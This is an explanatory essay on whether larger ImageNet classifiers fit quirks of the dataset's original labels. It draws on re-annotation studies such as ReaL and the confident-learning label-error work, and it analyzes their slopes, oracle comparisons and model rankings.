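# Do larger vision models fit the quirks of ImageNet's original labels? Evidence from re-annotated test sets

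## How ImageNet images got their labels and how models are scored against them

ImageNet-1k is a set of about 1.4 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes such as "school bus", "pier" or "tiger cat". Computer vision researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and name something in it. It grew out of ImageNet, a larger database whose makers wanted pictures for most English nouns. They created the smaller benchmark for a yearly competition that began in 2010, and its list of classes has not changed since 2012. "A model trained on ImageNet" usually means a model trained on this 2012 benchmark, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

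*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark's three parts: 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. The organizers kept the test labels private and scored competitors' answers on their own server. Researchers who wanted to score a model themselves used the validation set, because its labels were public and the model had not trained on its images. In practice, the validation set therefore serves as the test set. Accuracy on it is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

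A model can score higher on the validation images by recognizing objects better or by getting better at guessing which label ImageNet happens to attach. Several groups have tried to tell these apart by relabeling the images more carefully and rescoring old and new models. Here, an original label is the single class that an image has in the 2012 dataset, and a re-annotated label is a label, or set of labels, that the same image later received through a more careful procedure. A labeling quirk is a regular pattern in the original labeling that a model can predict.

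### A search query, then a yes-or-no question

The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each class, the makers of ImageNet entered the synonyms into several image search engines. To get more pictures, they also added words from the class above, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that every picture already has its label at this point. A picture found by searching for "pier" is either added to the dataset as "pier" or left out, though another search could still add it under a different label.

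Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. Each worker saw a grid of candidate pictures for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. Workers were told to select a picture even if it was cluttered, the object was partly hidden or there was more than one object. Several workers voted on each picture, and how many depended on the class. A good consensus might take five people for Burmese cats but far fewer for cats in general.

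Workers never chose between classes or even learned what the other classes were, so each image has one label even when several fit. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple that is labeled "strawberry". A program cannot determine which fruit to name. They knew about the problem, but labeling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. The label also does not reliably name the most prominent object. Tsipras and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 validation images and found 2,156 with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose something other than the original label as the main object.

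ImageNet's makers thought their labels were very good. Independent checkers had found 99.7% of labels correct in a sample of 80 categories from the larger database, and the organizers found five errors in 1,500 competition images. Volkov and colleagues, who re-annotated the whole validation set, estimated that about 12% of its labels were wrong. Part of this gap probably arises because people readily accept a proposed label when they see it by itself. In the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the original one for nearly 40% of the images.

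### Wrong labels, missing labels and duplicate classes

Some labels are plainly wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a black stork labeled "white stork". Sometimes most of a class is mislabeled. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) had an expert review the 50 validation images of the "black-footed ferret", a wild American species. One image showed the animal, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. WordNet lists plain "ferret" as a synonym for this class, so the search probably returned pictures of pets, and the workers accepted them as ferrets.

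Other labels are correct but incomplete. Kisel and colleagues show a validation image labeled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a monitor, a printer, a desk and an iPod. A model that answers "monitor" is correct about the image, but the standard score counts its answer as an error.

Some ImageNet classes duplicate each other. WordNet has separate entries for "sunglass", a convex lens used to light fires with the sun's rays, and "sunglasses", but both ImageNet classes contain pictures of sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" are a similar pair. A model can tell such classes apart only if the image searches for them returned slightly different pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found that models do well on some confusing pairs, likely for this reason, but that no model they tried did much better than chance on others.

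A labeling error is a quirk only if it follows a pattern. When domestic ferrets are labeled "black-footed ferret" more often than any other class, a model can learn that tendency, whereas one tired worker's wrong click contains no pattern to learn.

### Why unseen images do not expose the problem

Researchers usually test a model on unseen data to check that it hasn't merely memorized its training data. This works if the faults in the training labels do not recur in the test labels, but in ImageNet they do. The training images came from the larger database. The organizers gathered the remaining images up to three years later by the same strategy, including the same kind of query and the same question to workers, and split them at random into validation and test sets. A model that learns from the training images to call domestic ferrets "black-footed ferret" will therefore, more often than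 not, get credit for doing so on new images, which raises its held-out score. Northcutt and colleagues stress that this is not overfitting in the traditional sense, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data.

The training and validation sets do not match everywhere. Kisel and colleagues point out that the training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, with many kayaks mixed in, while every validation image for "canoe" shows a kayak. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A pattern that a model learns in training may not always improve its validation score, but for much of the dataset it will.

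### Two ways of scoring

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the model's first guess equals the original label. If pᵢ is the guess for image i and yᵢ its original label, then

top-1 accuracy = (number of images with pᵢ = yᵢ) / (number of images).

The competition used a more lenient measure, which let a model name five classes and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. A model could then name both the strawberry and the apple, but the measure can also count real mistakes as correct on pictures with only one object.

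The alternative is to collect every label that fits and accept any of them. If Lᵢ is the set of valid labels for image i, then

accuracy against a set of labels = (number of images with pᵢ in Lᵢ) / (number of images).

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of this kind, called ReaL accuracy. Volkov and colleagues add equivalent classes to each set, so that "laptop" counts wherever "notebook" does. Studies also differ in how they treat images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues leave them out, whereas *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts any answer to them as correct.

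The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because a prediction is more likely to match one of a set of labels than a single label. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on images with several objects than on images with one, but the difference almost disappeared when naming any visible object counted as correct. The relevant measure of whether models fit the original labels' quirks is therefore how the accuracy gap between two models changes when the labels change.

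### Capacity, and four models

A network's capacity is how complex a pattern it can fit. People usually gauge it by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, but this is only a rough guide. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a plain 34-layer network that fit its training data worse than an 18-layer one, even though the larger network could in principle represent everything the smaller one could.

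Their remedy was to add shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers. Two of the networks that recur in this debate, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, use these shortcuts. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, while ResNet-50 has 50 and needs about twice as much computation per image. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) presented NASNet, which repeats a building block found by an automated search. Its largest version has 88.9 million parameters and reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy. *EVA-02* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presented a model of the same name, which has 304 million parameters and reached 90.0%.

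These models differ in more than size. EVA-02, for instance, first learned to reproduce the internal features of a network trained to match images with text, and then trained on ImageNet labels. Comparing it with ResNet-18 therefore mixes the effects of capacity, age and training data.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, 80 show a single object and 20 show both a monitor and a desktop computer. The original label is "desktop computer" for 15 of these 20 and "monitor" for the other five. Two models recognize every object perfectly and differ only in which label they output when an image shows both objects. One picks between the two labels at random. The other has learned in training that "desktop computer" is the more common label for such images, and always outputs it.

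Both models get the 80 simple images right. On the other 20, the model that picks at random matches the original label 10 times on average, and the model with the habit matches it 15 times. Their top-1 accuracies are therefore 90% and 95%. Under re-annotated labels that accept both objects, both models score 100%.

If the model with the habit were also slightly worse at recognizing objects and got three of the simple images wrong, it would still score higher than the other model on the original labels, but lower on the re-annotated ones.

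| Model | Simple images right (of 80) | Two-object images right, original labels (of 20) | Top-1 accuracy | Accuracy against re-annotated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks either object at random | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Has learned the habit | 80 | 15 | 95% | 100% |
| Has learned the habit, recognizes objects less well | 77 | 15 | 92% | 97% |

In general, if a share m of the images shows two objects and the original labels name the more common one in a share q of those, a model that always names the more common object scores m × (q − ½) higher on the original labels than one that picks at random. Here that is 0.2 × 0.25, or five points. The gain could reach ten points if some detail of the picture, such as which object is nearer the middle, always revealed the label and the model learned it. By contrast, if two models both pick at random and one gets four more of the simple images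 right because it recognizes objects better, it leads by four points under either set of labels.

The example is close to a real case. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the images they examined from the class "desktop computer". They also compared real models with the random picker, which they call an "unbiased oracle".

### What "fitting the labels" can mean

Tsipras and colleagues describe a case in which models appear to have learned a regular pattern from ImageNet's labels. Pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often also show a military uniform, which people tend to name as the main object. Models still predict "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned that uniforms are common in pictures of that class, while the helmet is rare in pictures labeled "military uniform". Such a rule carries over to new images and raises the models' scores on them.

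A network with enough capacity can also memorize individual wrong labels, such as "white stork" for one training photograph of a black stork, but this doesn't help it classify other storks. It can even reduce accuracy. Kisel and colleagues (2024) found 797 validation images that are exact copies of training images but have different labels. When they removed these images, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet labels, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, which matches images with text and was not trained on ImageNet labels, rose from 84.61% to 85.27%. EfficientNetV2 had therefore been right on about 27% of the duplicates and OpenCLIP on about 44%, although EfficientNetV2 was more accurate overall. This would be expected if EfficientNetV2 had memorized the training copies' labels.

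Validation labels can also influence a model that never trained on them, because researchers use them to choose designs. Research groups try many architectures and settings, compare them on the same 50,000 validation images and keep those that score best. Some will score best by chance on those particular images, and others because they learn labeling habits well, whether or not anyone intended to select for that. Models differ in how much their design depended on these images. Zoph and colleagues, for example, searched for the NASNet architecture on CIFAR-10, a different and much smaller dataset, and turned to ImageNet only afterwards.

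If researchers collect new images and label them in the old way, models no longer benefit from luck with the 50,000 validation images, but a habit learned in training helps as much as before. If they keep the old images and replace each label with a set of valid ones, models no longer gain from guessing which of two visible objects the original label named. This holds whether a model learned to guess from its training labels or its designers favored models that guess well.

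## The case that newer models learned the labelers' habits

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) makes the most direct argument that newer models had partly learned the labelers' habits. For the paper, five researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind relabeled ImageNet's validation images and rescored about 30 models, from AlexNet, the 2012 breakthrough, to the best models of 2020. The project grew out of BiT-L, a large image classifier built by the Google Brain group. According to Synced's *Google & DeepMind Researchers Revamp ImageNet*, Lucas Beyer, who led the study, looked through BiT-L's supposed mistakes and suspected that most of them were faults in the labels. He told Synced that he expected to find some bad labels but didn't know what the study would conclude.

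### How the new labels came about

The original labelers had judged one proposed label at a time. Beyer and colleagues wanted raters to see the alternatives side by side, so that someone asked about "quill" would also see "feather boa". Raters can't consider all 1,000 classes for every image, so the researchers had models propose a short list of plausible labels for each.

"Are we done with ImageNet?" started with 19 models that differed in architecture, training method and whether they had learned from images outside ImageNet. Each image's list of candidate labels contained the original label, every model's first guess, and lower-ranked guesses in which a model was unusually confident compared with its scores for all other pairs of image and class. This produced 13 candidates per image on average, too many to check.

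To shorten the lists, five computer vision experts labeled 256 images by hand. The researchers then tested every subset of the 19 models for recall, the share of the experts' labels that the subset proposed, and precision, the share of its proposals that the experts accepted. Among the subsets with recall above 97%, they chose the one with the highest precision. It had six models, including BiT-L and the much older VGG-16, from 2014. Its recall was 97.1% and its precision 28.3%, about twice the precision of all 19 models together, and it cut the average list to 7.4 labels.

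If the models all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept that label without human review. This left 24,889 images for people to check. Five crowd workers judged each image, seeing up to eight candidate labels at a time. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each rater errs, without knowing the right answers, by finding the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement and disagreement. Votes from raters who err more often then count for less. For animals, which crowd workers often cannot tell apart, the researchers counted the original label as a sixth rater. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163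 images because they had no labels left.

These labels are only partly independent of the original ones. About half of the images kept their original label without being checked, and for animals the original label counted as a vote. Where a wrong label remained, a model that had learned to reproduce it was still scored as correct. This makes label-fitting harder to detect, so it is not a reason to doubt the study's finding.

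The new labels are also incomplete. A simple majority vote among the raters recovered only 71.8% of the labels that most experts had accepted. The Dawid–Skene method did better but could not restore everything the raters had overlooked. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the images in 2026 and found more than one valid label on 33.3% of them, compared with 14.9% in the 2020 labels. Some of this difference arose because they initially aimed to label every visible object, however small.

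### A weaker link between the two scores

Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by top-1 accuracy, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and fitted a straight line to each half:

ReaL accuracy = a + b × (top-1 accuracy).

The slope b, the number of points ReaL accuracy rises with each extra point of top-1 accuracy, was 0.86 for the weaker half of the models and 0.51 for the stronger half. Guessing which of several valid labels ImageNet used raises only top-1 accuracy, so the slope should fall if more of the stronger models' lead came from guessing.

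The difference between the slopes is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the models are not independent data points. Six of them, for example, are versions of one method, S4L. The paper also calls the stronger half "more recent", although it sorted the models by accuracy, not date. SimCLR and MoCo v2, both from 2020, fall in the weaker half. The result applies to the most accurate models of 2020, most of which were also new.

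The researchers also scored the original labels as if they were a model's answers. The original label was among the new ones for 90.02% of images. BiT-L (90.54%) scored slightly higher, as did Noisy Student, a Google network trained partly on another network's guesses. A combination of the three best models reached 91.20%.

A second comparison gave the same result. The researchers took the images on which a model disagreed with the original label and kept those where the new labels supported exactly one of the two. The new labels supported the original label clearly more often than they supported early models, but they supported the best models of 2020 more often than the original label. The researchers concluded that the original labels might be nearing the end of their usefulness, because a test cannot rank models well once its labels contain more errors than the models' predictions.

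A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score exactly 90.02%. BiT-L and Noisy Student scored higher, so they must have departed from the original labels and been right more often than wrong when they did. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that newer models learned only the labelers' habits. The two models may well have learned some of those habits, but they also learned to recognize objects that the labelers missed or misnamed.

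### The "unbiased oracle"

The researchers looked directly for the labelers' habits, because the slopes do not show where the extra top-1 points came from. They compared each model with the "unbiased oracle", an imaginary model that recognizes every object and picks one of the valid labels at random. A model that does much better than the oracle must be using some cue to the original label.

They used only the images whose original label was among the new labels, which removed those with plainly wrong labels. If image i has |Lᵢ| valid labels, the oracle matches the original label with probability 1/|Lᵢ|. For a class c with n images, its expected accuracy is

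oracle accuracy for c = (1/n) × (sum of 1/|Lᵢ| over the images in c).

The researchers kept the classes in which the oracle scored below 90%, but left out fine-grained animal classes, where raters' errors could make a clear picture look ambiguous. This left 253 classes. Some are near-duplicates, such as "bathtub" and "tub", and others name objects that often appear together, such as "hammer" and "nail". They sorted each model's accuracies on these classes from highest to lowest and compared the resulting curve with the oracle's.

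BiT-L and Noisy Student were above the oracle along the curve, which is stronger evidence than a high score on one class. A model could beat the oracle on "desktop computer" by giving that answer whenever it saw a computer and a monitor together, but it would then get every such picture labeled "monitor" wrong and fall below the oracle at the other end of the curve.

Beyer and colleagues give five classes as examples. Besides Noisy Student and VGG-16, they show Assemble-ResNet-152, a residual network that combines many published improvements.

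| Original label | Classes that most often appear with it | Oracle | VGG-16 | Assemble-ResNet-152 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | monitor (87%), keyboard (78%) | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Muzzle | German shepherd (5%), holster (5%) | 73.8% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Convertible | car wheel (40%), grille (17%) | 73.0% | 78.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Cucumber | zucchini (20%), bell pepper (9%) | 74.2% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
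| Swing | chain (12%), sweatshirt (2%) | 87.5% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

"Are We Done with ImageNet?" infers that "a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet" came from exploiting biases in the labeling, and suggests that this could explain why the gains carried over only partly to accuracy on the re-annotated ReaL labels.

The table is stronger evidence that such biases exist than it is for a claim about progress. On "desktop computer", the most striking example, VGG-16, a 2014 model, already scored twice as high as the oracle. The percentages for this class are consistent with a total of 45 images, which would mean that VGG-16 matched 27 and the two newer models matched 32 each. The older network had therefore already learned most of whatever cue leads a model to answer "desktop computer" instead of "monitor".

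On "muzzle", "cucumber" and "swing", VGG-16 scores below the oracle and the newer models score above it, which looks more like a habit that only newer models learned. But unlike the oracle, which recognizes every object by definition, VGG-16 misses some. When accuracy on "muzzle" rises from 55% to 100%, the gain may come partly from recognizing the muzzle at all and partly from naming it instead of the dog that wears it. The class accuracies in the paper combine both effects. One could separate them by taking only the images on which a model named a valid object and measuring how often that object was the one in the original label.

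In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) examined 962 models and counted the top-1 errors in which the model had named another object in the picture. This count first rises with accuracy, because better models more often name something that is there, but it falls among the most accurate models. The fall is probably because these models more often choose the same valid object as the original label, which Peychev and colleagues attribute to labeling biases. The count would also fall if the models more often named objects that are not in the picture, but that is unlikely in models that are becoming more accurate.

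They did the same for classes that overlap in meaning, such as "tusker" and "African elephant". More accurate models made fewer errors of this kind for animals and other organisms, but more for man-made objects.

### Habit or prominence?

A model can beat the oracle without having learned the habits of ImageNet's labelers. The oracle gives every visible object the same chance, but people and search engines don't describe pictures that way. A photograph labeled "convertible" usually shows the car's wheels too, yet someone who had never heard of ImageNet would call it a picture of a convertible. If the original label tends to name the most prominent object, a model that does the same will beat the oracle, and few people would call this exploiting a bias.

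In the images with several objects annotated for Tsipras and colleagues' study, the original label differed from the annotators' main object about 30% of the time. A model that always named the main object could therefore match the original label on up to 70% of these images. A model that picked an object at random would match it on at most half, since every image has at least two objects. A preference for prominent objects alone could put a model well above the oracle.

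But prominence cannot be the whole explanation. On the other 30% of images, a model that followed prominence would do worse than random picking, because it would name the annotators' choice and miss the original label. Tsipras and colleagues found that models matched the original label on these images much more often than random picking would. They concluded that the models were relying on features that people do not consider salient. Models also do better than chance on some pairs of near-duplicate classes, where prominence is no help because there is only one object to name.

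The models of 2020 had therefore learned some regular patterns in the labels that people looking at the pictures would not follow. But the oracle test overstates how much they gained from this, because it counts every departure from random choice as bias, including the sensible choice to name the main object. Errors in the new labels also affect the comparison. The oracle's score is too low if raters accepted both "cucumber" and "zucchini" for a single vegetable they could not identify, and too high if they overlooked a valid object.

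### A ceiling near 91%

The slope could also be lower for the stronger models because the new labels contain errors and omissions, which would keep even a perfect model below 100% ReaL accuracy. If the best achievable score is about 91%, strong models' scores will cluster just below it and the line through them will flatten, whether or not the models learned the labelers' habits.

Later results support this. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained ViT-G/14, a network with nearly two billion parameters. It reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy on the original labels, 2.91 points above BiT-L, but its ReaL accuracy of 90.81% was only 0.27 points higher than BiT-L's. The four researchers, three of whom had also worked on the ReaL study, took this as a sign that ImageNet classification was close to saturation. A year earlier, Beyer had told Synced that the new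 labels would probably keep ImageNet useful for a few more years.

The scores have hardly changed since then. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the strongest image models of its time, including one with 22 billion parameters, and the highest ReaL accuracy among them is 90.9%. The DINOv3 model learns from images without labels and uses ImageNet's labels only to train a final layer. It scores 0.7 to 0.9 points below two other leading models on the original labels, but is within 0.1 points of them on ReaL accuracy.

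Models score much higher against better labels, which suggests that the ceiling on their ReaL accuracy comes from the 2020 labels rather than the models. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) scored a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy on 20,000 validation images for which experts had listed the valid labels. The model reached 96.3%. Five reviewers then examined all 676 remaining mistakes and found that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was at fault. These corrections raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. This figure is not strictly comparable with ReaL accuracy, because the reviewers merged some overlapping classes and examined this model's answers. But if such models are right about 98% of the time, most of the "errors" that keep them near 91% on ReaL are probably errors in the labels.

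A ceiling would explain why ReaL accuracy stopped rising, but not why top-1 accuracy continued to rise. Some of ViT-G/14's extra 2.91 points may reflect real improvements that the 2020 labels cannot register, such as telling apart two species that the raters confused. The rest would come from better prediction of the original labels, which is what Beyer and colleagues claimed. Their two slopes cannot show how large each part was. The ceiling probably mattered less in 2020 than later, because the weakest models in the stronger half had a ReaL accuracy of about 85% and still had room to improve.

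### What raters thought of the remaining mistakes

If a model only gets better at guessing which valid label ImageNet used, it will make fewer false mistakes, where its answer was right and the label was wrong or incomplete, but its real mistakes will remain. A follow-up study by Beyer and colleagues provides a way to check this. They showed raters images that a model got wrong according to either the original or the new labels, along with the model's answer, the supposedly correct labels and example images of the classes. The raters decided whether the answer was a clear mistake, not a mistake, or impossible to judge.

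Clear mistakes fell steadily as top-1 accuracy rose under both sets of labels. The researchers took this as evidence of "genuine progress on both benchmarks". Raters thought many of the remaining mistakes were not wrong, and this was much more common with the original labels than with the new ones. The new labels removed more than half of the labeling errors, but they were no better for finely divided classes such as dog breeds, where raters often could not decide which answer was right.

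Two other findings agree with this. In the same paper, models whose first guess was more often valid also had more valid second and third guesses, although their training had rewarded only one label per image. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators whether the objects that models named were in the pictures. More accurate models gave fewer wrong answers that almost no annotator accepted. But the researchers also warned that annotators accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the original labels. Ordinary crowd workers might therefore no longer be able to tell whether further gains were real.

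Expert reviewers in the study by Vasudevan and colleagues still classed about 40% of the model's 378 confirmed mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one case, the model labeled a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review to apply it to all 962 models. Their program set aside errors with a milder explanation, such as a missing label or a confusion between two similar instruments, and counted the rest as severe. As top-1 accuracy rose, severe errors made up a smaller share of all errors. For man-made objects, that share fell about three times as fast above 80% accuracy. The models that best matched the labelers' choice among several valid objects were thus also the ones whose errors were least often severe.

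## The case that smaller models do better on corrected labels

In the ReaL study, models that scored higher on the original labels usually scored higher on the new ones too, though by a smaller margin. A year later, Northcutt and colleagues reported a reversal. They corrected 1,428 wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set and compared 34 models on those images alone. ResNet-18, one of the smaller models, ranked first, while NASNet-large, the most accurate on the original labels, ranked 29th. The researchers concluded that people with badly labeled data might be better off with smaller models.

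### How a program picked the suspicious labels

Having people check all 50,000 images would have been expensive, so the researchers used a program to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. The program used confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019). This method requires only the existing labels and a model's estimated probability of every class for each image.

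The estimates must be out-of-sample, meaning the model has not trained on the label it is being used to check. Otherwise it might repeat that label. The researchers usually trained a model on the training set, fine-tuned it on part of the test set, and applied it to the rest, rotating the parts until every test image had an estimate. For ImageNet, they started from a published ResNet-50 instead of training their own model.

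The method then sets a threshold for each class:

threshold for class j = average probability of class j over the images labeled j.

If the model is overconfident about dogs, the threshold for "dog" rises too, so the method doesn't flag too many images as likely dogs.

Next, the method counts likely mistakes. If an image is labeled "fox" but its probability of being a dog reaches the threshold for "dog", it counts as a likely dog. An image that passes several thresholds counts only toward the most probable of those classes, and one that passes none is left out. In an example from MIT's lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, 100 images labeled "dog", 56 labeled "fox" and 32 labeled "cow" count as likely dogs.

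The method scales these counts to match the number of images with each label. This gives an estimate of how often each true class receives each label, and therefore of the total share of wrong labels. If that share is r and there are n images, the method flags the r × n images with the lowest margin:

margin = (probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other class).

For ImageNet it flagged 5,440 images, or 10.9% of the validation set.

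Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an image's true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every picture of a leopard has the same chance of each wrong label. *Confident Learning* proves that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if this assumption holds and the model's probabilities are not too far off. ImageNet does not meet these conditions, because some images, such as a picture of a monitor on a desk, have no single true class. The images the method flags are therefore only candidates for label errors. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet's training set, 58% had a wrong label, more than one fitting label or a class that overlapped with another.

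### The vote of five workers

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged validation image to five workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers also saw example pictures of two classes, the original label and the class the model predicted, in random order. They said whether the image showed the first class, the second, both or neither. They spent about five seconds on each image.

The researchers kept the original label if at least three workers chose it alone, as happened for 2,524 images. They counted the other 2,916 as label errors, and so estimated that at least 6% of the validation set is mislabeled. But on 597 of those 2,916 images, most workers saw both classes, such as a mantis on a fence with the label "mantis". For another 293 images most workers chose neither class, and for 598 there was no majority. Most workers rejected the original label in favor of the model's suggestion on only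 the remaining 1,428.

The researchers divided the validation set accordingly.

| Set | Images in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not flagged, or flagged but the workers kept the original label | 47,084 |
| Correctable | Most workers chose the suggested label instead | 1,428 |
| Unknown-label | Most workers chose both or neither, or there was no majority | 1,488 |

Corrected accuracy is the share of right answers on the benign and correctable sets combined, with correctable images scored against their new labels. The researchers left out the unknown-label set because its images have no single right answer. Noise prevalence is the correctable set's share of the remaining images, which is 1,428 / 48,512, or 2.9%.

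The corrected labels also contain mistakes. One picture was originally labeled "tick". The model predicted "scorpion" and the workers agreed, but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. The three researchers and an experienced labeler later reviewed 934 of the flagged images more slowly, looking up unfamiliar classes. They considered 165 correctable, compared with 205 in the workers' vote.

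### One ranking that holds and one that reverses

The researchers tested 34 trained networks, or checkpoints, from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. All had trained on ImageNet's original labels.

Removing or correcting the errors left the ranking of the 34 models largely unchanged over the whole test set, but the ranking changed completely on the correctable set alone. The table shows seven of the models. Their accuracy on all 50,000 images comes from *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (2019), which Northcutt published on GitHub as cgnorthcutt.

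| Model | All images, original labels | Correctable set, original labels | Correctable set, corrected labels | Rank on correctable set, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.83% | 19.61% | 66.32% | 1 → 29 |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 77.62% | 15.27% | 70.45% | 5 → 16 |
| Xception (Keras) | 77.18% | 17.65% | 68.28% | 2 → 24 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.06% | 13.52% | 73.74% | 20 → 2 |
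| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.35% | 14.85% | 66.81% | 9 → 28 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.37% | 6.51% | 82.42% | 34 → 1 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.50% | 11.06% | 58.96% | 31 → 34 |

NASNet-large remains far ahead of ResNet-18 on the corrected ImageNet test set as a whole, because only 1,428 images are correctable. On those images, NASNet-large predicted the original label 280 times and the corrected one 947 times, while ResNet-18 predicted them 93 and 1,177 times. Switching to the corrected labels therefore moves the comparison by 417 images in ResNet-18's favor. That is 0.86% of the 48,512 images scored, and NASNet-large had been ahead by more than 12 percentage points.

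The paper's introduction describes NASNet as "in fact worse than ResNet-18" on corrected labels, in a passage about real-world data with many wrong labels. NASNet does worse on the correctable set, and on test sets where correctable images are common enough, but not on ImageNet as a whole.

### How strong the reversal is

The results on the correctable set support the narrower claim that more accurate models are more likely to reproduce a wrong label. A good test is how often a model gave the original, wrong label, counting only images where it gave either that label or the corrected one. Low corrected accuracy is not enough to show this, because a model can also miss the corrected label by naming a third class. From the paper's figures, the share of wrong labels is 7% for ResNet-18, 15% for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, 17% for ResNet-101, 18% for ResNet-152 and 23% for NASNet-large. The five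 ResNets are all PyTorch checkpoints that differ mainly in depth, and the share never falls as they get deeper.

But ResNet-18 is an outlier. Its corrected accuracy is 8.7 points higher than the second-placed model's, a larger gap than the one between second place and 31st. This may be related to how the correctable images were selected.

Northcutt and colleagues describe a negative correlation, in which the models that do best on the original labels of the correctable set do worst on the corrected ones. The correlation calculated from their table is only −0.17 across all 34 models, and +0.18 without ResNet-18. The overall correlation is weak because AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, the three least accurate models overall, do badly on both sets of labels. Without those three, it is −0.70, or −0.46 if ResNet-18 is also left out. Among reasonably accurate models, then, those that match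 more of the wrong labels tend to match fewer of the corrected ones.

The measure itself also produces some of the negative correlation. A model's first guess can't match both the original and the corrected label, so whenever it matches a wrong original label, it misses the corrected one. Top-5 accuracy allows a model five guesses, which can include both labels, and the researchers found that the negative correlation disappears with this measure. They suggest that this is because many of the models were trained to get their first guess right, so their first guesses fitted the label errors.

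When NASNet-large's first guess is wrong, the corrected label is usually among its next four. That label is its first guess on 66.32% of the images and among its first five on 96.57%. ResNet-18 still ranks first on top-5 accuracy, with 99.58%, and NASNet-large ranks 25th, but the models differ much less than on top-1 accuracy, and 31 of the 34 score above 95%.

### When the smaller model overtakes the larger one

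Many datasets have more wrong labels than ImageNet, so the researchers asked how common such labels would have to be for the smaller model to do better overall. They simulated noisier test sets by removing benign images at random and keeping all the correctable ones, which raises the noise prevalence without new labeling.

If N is the noise prevalence, a model's corrected accuracy is

corrected accuracy = N × (accuracy on correctable images) + (1 − N) × (accuracy on benign images).

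Let d_B be the larger model's lead on benign images and d_C the smaller model's lead on correctable ones. The smaller model gains N × d_C from the correctable images and loses (1 − N) × d_B on the benign ones. It wins if

N × d_C > (1 − N) × d_B,

which is the same as

N > d_B / (d_B + d_C).

For example, if the larger model leads by two points on benign images and the smaller one leads by eight on correctable images, the smaller model scores higher overall once more than 20% of the test set is correctable. If the two leads are equal, more than half of the test set must be correctable for the smaller model to score higher.

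The paper's best-known result is a crossing of this kind. According to its abstract, ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabeled images "increases by just 6%". The increase is six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%, which makes mislabeled images three times as common. To reach 9%, the researchers had to remove more than two thirds of the benign images. An earlier version of the paper by Northcutt and colleagues puts the crossing at 8.6%. The result hardly changes if all five workers must agree on a correction. The correctable set then shrinks to 468 images, the starting prevalence falls to 1.0%, and the first crossing comes at 8%.

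### Which ResNet-50?

The 34 models include two ResNet-50 checkpoints, one from PyTorch and one from Keras. They have the same architecture, but their accuracies differ by 4.7 points on the whole validation set and by 6.9 points on the correctable set with corrected labels. The abstract does not specify which checkpoint ResNet-18 overtakes at 9%.

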